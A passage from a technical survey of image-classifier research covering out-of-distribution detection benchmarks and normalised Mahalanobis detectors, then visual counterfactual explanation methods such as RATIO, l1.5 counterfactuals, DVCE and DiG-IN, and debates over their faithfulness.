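$$d_c(x)=(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

where h(x) is the feature vector, μ_c the average for class c, and Σ a covariance matrix that describes how the training features vary around their class averages. It rejects x if even the smallest of these distances is too large. Using one Σ for every class assumes that all classes vary in the same way. In the ViT this is roughly true, but in SwinV2 the feature lengths vary far more, both between classes and within them.

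Suppose the average features of a class are (10, 0) and Σ is the identity matrix, so d is the ordinary squared distance. A clear picture of the class might have features (25, 0), which point in the same direction as the average but are unusually long, giving a distance of 225. An OOD image with features (0, 1) points in a different direction, but its distance is only 101, so the detector scores it as a better match for the class. Images with little variation, such as a black one, tend to produce short feature vectors, which explains why the detector accepts them as in-distribution.

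The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages, the covariance and the distances. The class average becomes (1, 0), the clear picture now has a distance of 0, and the OOD image has a distance of 2. The change needs no retraining, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that it adds no settings to tune.

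Müller and Hein tested the normalised detector on 44 ImageNet networks and found consistent improvements. A large ConvNeXt V2 network reached an FPR of 18.4% on NINCO, the best result at the time. Normalisation cut the mismatch between the class variances by more than half for SwinV2 but left it unchanged for the ViT that already worked well. In the independent test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which used a much harder set of images, the normalised detector or its relative version had the lowest FPR on six of eight networks.

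### OpenOOD and the 2026 comparison

NINCO soon became part of OpenOOD, a shared benchmark and code library for detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it as one of two difficult test sets for ImageNet. The other is the full SSB-hard set of 49,000 images, about 42% of which are contaminated according to the audit. Textures is one of the three easier sets. OpenOOD removed more than 2,000 overlapping images from two test sets for its CIFAR benchmarks, so keeping all of SSB-hard is difficult to justify.

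Papers that use the benchmark inherit the problem. For example, *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) directly adopted both SSB-hard and NINCO. ImageNet-OOD is a cleaner alternative, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes as a manually curated collection of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

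Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 to test the common belief that a more accurate classifier is better at detection. They also used OpenOOD, adding NINCO's unit tests and two sets of digits and clothing. Up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, the average AUROC rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). However, most networks in this range were adversarially trained, so the trend may reflect that training method more than accuracy. Above 76.2%, the correlation was very weakly negative (−0.08), which is enough to show that better training recipes don't automatically improve detection.

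The pairing of detector and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activations, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely and it lost much of its advantage on networks with modern training. Many such detectors worked best, or nearly so, on the original ResNet-50, probably because their inventors developed them on it. GRAM, a 2020 method that uses statistics from many layers, ranked slightly lower on average (6.54) but was more consistent.

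Krumpl and colleagues also separated the ImageNet images that a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. Confidence distinguished the correctly classified images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC fell to 67.7% for the misclassified ones. GRAM scored 89.7% on both. Confidence thus partly detects the network's own mistakes, while GRAM responds to something else about the image. The study covers only one architecture in depth and omits the normalised Mahalanobis detector, so it doesn't show which method is best today.

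### What should count as out-of-distribution

The audit's figures depend on its strict definition of out-of-distribution (OOD), which excludes any image containing an ImageNet object. One example shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. Bitterwolf and colleagues say a detector may accept this picture because it contains an ImageNet object. Zhang and colleagues define OOD by an image's label, so a detector should reject the picture if its label is "flying fox". Their rule better suits an application that has to name the main animal, while the audit's suits one that searches for any known object.

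Researchers also disagree about whether familiar objects in an unfamiliar form count as OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, since it is still a dog, and they offer a second version of their benchmark that includes such images. Under their mathematical definition, however, a set of images is OOD if nearly all of it lies where the training distribution has almost no probability, which could also be true of a set of very blurry dogs.

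ImageNet itself contains OOD images. In 2026, ReImageNet relabelled the 50,000 validation images and could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these, with a third joining them for disputed cases. The annotators confirmed 655 as OOD, found an ImageNet object in 962, and could not decide on the remaining 980. Even among the 474 images that ReImageNet had marked as showing no ImageNet class, they found an ImageNet object in 197, so careful people using the same list of classes can often disagree on difficult images.

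The 655 images became a new test set, on which the best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. One image, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. The training images were collected in a similar way and may contain similar mistakes. If so, the network has learned to accept some of these animals as members of ImageNet classes.

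SigLIP 2, a model that links images and text, was much better at rejecting the 655 OOD images when it could also compare them with the names of classes other than ImageNet's. It accepted 71.8% of them when it had only the ImageNet class names, and 51.3% when a language model added about 20 similar but different classes for each ImageNet class. With the correct names of the OOD objects, which no real detector would have, it accepted 6.0%.

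## Visual counterfactual explanations from robust classifiers

A visual counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. This helps show what in the image led to the original answer, which an error rate doesn't reveal. For a photograph of a cheetah, the explanation might be the same photograph with the smallest realistic change that makes the classifier answer "leopard". If the spots change shape, the classifier has probably learned something sensible about leopards. If a tree appears in the background instead, the classifier may be relying on the surroundings.

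Such an image should be valid, meaning that the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence. It should also look realistic and stay close to the original. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, define the counterfactual of an image x for a target class t as

$$x^{(t)}=\arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^d,\ \|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon} p_t(z)$$

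A visual counterfactual for class t is the image within distance ε of the original image x to which the classifier gives the highest probability of t. A targeted adversarial attack solves the same problem, and on an ordinary network the result is an adversarial example. When Augustin and colleagues generated counterfactuals for such a network, its confidence in the target class rose sharply, but only fine noise appeared in the image.

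### Why robustness makes the changes visible

Suppose a network computes its score for "cat" by adding a measure of ear shape to 20 times a measure of a faint pixel pattern. Changing the pattern by 0.1 raises the score as much as changing the ears by 2, so the search for a counterfactual changes the pattern, and a person sees no difference. Adversarial training penalises this network heavily, because an attacker allowed to change the image by 0.5 can shift the score by 10 through the pattern alone. A network that withstands such attacks has to give the pattern little weight, so the search has to change the ears to raise the score.

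When CIFAR-10 images were altered to change the prediction of an adversarially trained network, they gained visible features of the new class, such as pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and trucks, and antlers for deer. These features appeared once the l2 distance from the original image reached about 1.0, twice the usual limit in robustness tests. The altered images are no longer adversarial examples in the strict sense, since a person would also see signs of the new class.

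### RATIO: robust on task images, unsure around others

Adversarially trained networks can still be overconfident about unfamiliar images, where the search may reach high confidence before any recognisable feature appears. RATIO, short for Robustness via Adversarial Training on In- and Out-distribution, combines adversarial training with ACET, which lowers confidence around unrelated images. It minimises

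$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|z-x\|_2\le\varepsilon_i}-\log p_y(z)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max_{\|z-x'\|_2\le\varepsilon_o}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)\right]$$

The first term is adversarial training on the task images x, and the second is ACET around the outliers x′, using the outlier exposure loss. For CIFAR-10, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, ε_o was 1, and ε_i was 0.25 or 0.5.

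The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. Robust accuracy uses an l2 limit of 0.5, and adversarial AUROC uses an l2 limit of 1.0.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Adversarial AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2 | 0.0 | 94.2 | 1.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 8.7 |
| ACET | 94.1 | 52.3 | 94.7 | 81.9 |
| Adversarial training, ε_i = 0.25 | 94.0 | 65.0 | 92.7 | 42.0 |
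| Adversarial training, ε_i = 0.5 | 90.8 | 70.4 | 88.9 | 57.4 |
| RATIO, ε_i = 0.25 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 95.0 | 84.3 |
| RATIO, ε_i = 0.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 95.6 | 83.6 |

Training on outliers also made the network more robust on the task's own images. With ε_i = 0.25, RATIO was as robust as adversarial training with twice that limit, and 2.7 points more accurate on ordinary images. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the outliers act as extra training data, since both terms of the loss train the network to keep its output constant within a small region. The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-100, where RATIO reached 74.4%, compared with 81.5% for normal training. The researchers measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and the adversarial AUROC with APGD, so both figures are upper bounds.

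On CIFAR-10 images, RATIO's counterfactuals looked much like those from adversarial training. On unfamiliar images, however, the adversarially trained network became highly confident before strong class features were visible, while RATIO's confidence generally rose only after they appeared. The researchers based this comparison on their own inspection of example images. They also note that many counterfactuals for larger ImageNet photographs were recognisably synthetic, with features in the wrong places.

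### Sparse counterfactuals and the l1.5 distance

On ImageNet, counterfactuals within an l2 limit often change the whole photograph, including the background. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, tried the l1 distance instead, but it concentrated the change on too few pixels and gave some of them unnatural, extreme colours. They settled on a distance in between:

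$$\|x-z\|_{1.5}=\left(\sum_i |x_i-z_i|^{1.5}\right)^{1/1.5}$$

This helps because of how their optimiser distributes the change across pixels. If the network were linear with gradient w, the best change to pixel value i within an $l_p$ limit would be proportional to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$, unless the value reached 0 or 1 first. If a pixel on the object has a gradient of 3 and one in the background has a gradient of 1, the object pixel changes three times as much under l2 and nine times as much under l1.5. Under l1, only the object pixel changes until it reaches the end of its range.

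APGD has to project each step back into the allowed set, and no efficient projection exists for l1.5. Boreiko and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe method, which needs none. Each round has two steps:

1. Treat the network as linear around the current image $x^k$ and compute the best point $s^k$ in the entire allowed set, using the rule above.
2. Move part of the way there, to $x^{k+1}=(1-\gamma^k)x^k+\gamma^k s^k$.

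The new image stays within the limit because the allowed set is convex and the image lies between two of its points. The share γ shrinks with the step number k as $M/(2+\sqrt{k})$, and the method adjusts M, which is at most 2, during the search. With M = 2, step 64 covers a fifth of the way between the two points. With 75 steps, the method reached a higher target probability than any of the fixed schedules tested.

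Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged counterfactuals for 94 changes of class. The table gives the percentage of images with each property. The last row gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures realism by comparing how a standard network represents the generated images and real ones. A lower FID is better.

| | l1 | l1.5 | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 23.5 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
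| Shows meaningful features of the target class | 37.5 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Change is subtle but understandable | 34.7 | 49.1 | 41.5 |
| FID | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The advantage of l1.5 over l2 is statistically significant for realism and subtlety but not large. Even with the best distance, the judges found most of the images unrealistic.

The method also works only on robust networks. The robust network in this study classified 57.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, while a normally trained ResNet-50 reached 76.0%. Developers mostly want explanations for the more accurate, normally trained networks.

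### Diffusion counterfactuals and the cone projection

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko et al., 2022) extended the idea to ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that DiffPure uses to clean images. The method, DVCE, adds noise to the original photograph and uses the generator to remove it in 100 steps, half the full process. Starting halfway preserves the rough layout of the picture.

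At each step, the method estimates what the finished image will look like, because the classifier was not trained on noisy images. It then shifts the next step to raise the probability of the target class and keep the l1 distance to the original small. It rescales the gradients for these two goals to a standard length, so the same pair of weights, 0.1 and 0.15, works for all images and classifiers.

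With an ordinary classifier, this produced almost no visible change. A Swin Transformer reached 99% confidence that a ladybird was a weevil, although the picture looked nearly the same. The method therefore also uses the gradient w of an adversarially trained network. If w lies within 30° of v, the gradient of the examined classifier, the method follows w. Otherwise it follows the direction on the edge of that 30° cone closest to w:

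$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}+\sin(30^\circ)\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of w at right angles to v. If v points east and w points north, u points 30° north of east. A small step in that direction raises the examined classifier's log-probability for the target class at 87% of the greatest possible rate.

Augustin and colleagues compared DVCE with the l1.5 method and with Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that they adapted to generate visual counterfactual explanations. Twenty researchers judged the images in the last three columns.

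| Method | Mean l1 change | Mean confidence | FID | Class features | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 12,799 | 93.2% | 17.6 | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| l1.5 | 5,139 | 94.5% | 25.6 | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
| Blended Diffusion | 35,678 | 82.5% | 27.9 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion did best on realism partly because some of its images hardly differed from the original or showed no features of the target class. To keep unchanged photographs from getting a good FID, the researchers split the classes into two halves, always changed images from one half into classes from the other, and compared the results with real images from the target half.

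The comparison used the same robust network for all three methods because the l1.5 method requires a robust one. DVCE therefore ran without its cone projection, and the table doesn't measure how good DVCE's explanations are for ordinary classifiers.

### DiG-IN: searching over the inputs of an image generator

DVCE needs a robust classifier and a generator trained on the right dataset. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) replaces both with Stable Diffusion, a general text-to-image generator. Stable Diffusion's output depends only on the starting noise and the encoded text, so the method adjusts these inputs until the final image has the desired effect on a classifier.

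To make a counterfactual, the method first uses a language model that can process images to caption the photograph, for example "an image of a dog at the beach". It then finds inputs with which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph almost exactly, and replaces "dog" with "cat" in the caption. Twenty optimisation steps raise the classifier's confidence in "cat", with a penalty for changes outside the outline of the original animal. Changes to the animal itself aren't penalised, so its shape and colour can change more freely than under an l1 or l2 limit.

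To avoid adversarial noise, the method averages the gradient over 16 random crops of the picture with a little noise added. The generator also helps because it tends to turn small changes to its input into meaningful changes in the picture.

Thirty volunteers compared DiG-IN with DVCE on 30 images. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's counterfactuals as realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's, and saw meaningful features of the target class in 81.3% of DiG-IN's and 63.7% of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE in 18.1%. The study excluded images for which either method reached less than 80% confidence, so it doesn't show how often each method fails.

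### Finding misleading cues in ImageNet

Counterfactuals for "granny smith", a green apple, repeatedly contained something like text. Boreiko and colleagues checked the class's roughly 1,300 training images and found 90 with a watermark, 53 of them from the photo agency iStockphoto. They added the iStockphoto watermark to the test images. The table shows precision, the share of images classified as "granny smith" that show one.

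| Network | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 61.1% | 43.8% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.3% | 53.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 90.3% | 68.3% |

The experiment on real photographs is stronger evidence than the counterfactuals themselves, because it confirmed the cue they had suggested, even for two networks that were not used to make them.

Other discoveries came from comparing the counterfactuals with the training images. Counterfactuals for "white shark" often contained a grid instead of a shark, and many training photographs show the bars of a diver's cage. Those for "tench", a fish, contained human hands and faces because anglers often hold up their catch. Augustin and colleagues found that counterfactuals for "bee" showed flowers without a bee, and that those for "tiger cat" showed a tiger's face. The training images for "tiger cat" include tigers.

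DiG-IN revealed mistakes in CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with encoded class names. Augustin and colleagues searched for images that CLIP assigned to a class with high confidence while a network trained on ImageNet didn't. The results included a spoon on a wooden table for "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge for "steel arch bridge". The researchers found many real photographs on the web that caused the same two mistakes, but few that resembled a third result, the words "space bar" in front of a starry sky.

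CLIP labelled 14% of ImageNet's viaduct images as steel arch bridges. Counterfactuals that corrected these errors mostly changed the shape of the arches, which suggests that CLIP separates the two classes by shape rather than material.

The method can also target a single unit in a network's last layer. Raising the activity of one unit added sand to a photograph of a fiddler crab, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits greatly changed the network's confidence in "fiddler crab", even though the crab itself hardly changed.

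The RATIO paper gives an example from medicine, where a counterfactual could show how an X-ray would have to differ for a classifier to change its diagnosis. A doctor who acts on such an image has to know that its features come from the classifier.

### Does the picture show what the classifier uses?

The l1.5 method uses only the classifier being examined, so any feature in the picture comes from that classifier. DVCE adds a generator and a second, robust classifier, and either could be the source of a convincing feature. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) call DVCE's images "confounded" by the robust classifier. Whenever the robust classifier's gradient lies outside the 30° cone, the part of the step it contributes is at right angles to the examined classifier's gradient. To a first approximation, that part does not change the examined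 classifier's confidence, but it may produce much of what a person sees.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with a network that had random weights, so there was nothing to explain. They ran DVCE on 300 photographs, and five trained classifiers recognised the target class in 14% to 23% of the results. Without the cone projection, they recognised it in at most 4%, so the robust network had supplied nearly all of the features.

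The random network never assigned an image to the target class, so checking its predictions would have caught these cases. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding every image that fails this check. The check helps less with trained networks. With the cone projection, an ordinary ConvNeXt assigned 95% of its counterfactuals to the target class, and four other classifiers agreed on 28% to 54% of them. Without the projection, ConvNeXt still assigned 83% to the target class, but the others agreed on only 1% to 20%. Most of the features that other networks could recognise therefore depended on the robust network's gradient.

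Augustin and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in 2022. When they replaced the robust network with two others of different designs, the pictures varied no more than they did between random seeds. They also tried other angles and found that class features were often missing at 15° or less, so they chose 30° as a compromise that stays fairly close to the examined classifier's gradient.

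The first test shows that the choice of robust network matters little, but it does not establish that the features come from the examined classifier, because robust networks trained on the same photographs may supply similar features. Changing only the examined classifier is a more informative test. DVCE's pictures do differ between classifiers, for example in the roofs and towers added to a church, but the evidence consists of selected examples.

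DiG-IN avoids the robust network, but its generator usually produces an object of the target class before the classifier has any influence. Augustin and colleagues reply that the classifier often has low confidence in the target class for this first picture. In one example, changing the breed in the caption from Walker hound to redbone gave a confidence of 0%, which the optimisation raised to 99%. They also guided the generator with four different classifiers and found that the choice of classifier can strongly affect the picture. They acknowledge that the method could miss a weakness if Stable Diffusion can't generate the images that would expose it.

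Farid and colleagues use the generator as a filter instead. They divide the image into patches and keep the examined classifier's gradient only where it points in roughly the same direction as the generator's own change towards the target class. Only the examined classifier then steers the image towards that class. But the filter may remove a cue that the classifier uses, such as a watermark, if the generator doesn't associate it with the class.

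Recent work treats faithfulness as a separate goal from realism. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that revealing the right feature matters more than image quality. Even a realistic change can exploit a local quirk that reveals little about how the classifier behaves elsewhere. They therefore train a smoother copy of the classifier and follow the copy's gradients until the original classifier changes its answer. The copy is still a second network, but it is trained to match the original classifier's behaviour. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) adds that methods relying on a pretrained generator can drift away from the original image, which makes the explanation harder to interpret.

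Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the generator, with a layer of concepts that people can understand. This removes the need for a separate classifier for noisy images, which could distort the result. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, their method changed the prediction at least as often as earlier methods, and its images stayed closer to the originals. However, it explains only the built-in classifier, so it is of limited use for examining a classifier that has already been trained.

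*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a faithful counterfactual should be realistic, that similar images nearby should get the same new label, and that the change should follow the direction that shifts the classifier's decision most directly. Nobody can check these conditions directly for real images, so the paper tests how often a counterfactual also changes the answer of a retrained copy of the classifier. This test catches changes that depend on quirks of one network's weights. It can't establish that a visible feature came from the examined classifier, since a generator that draws a convincing leopard would probably change both networks' answers. It could also reject a correct explanation of a flaw that only the original network has.
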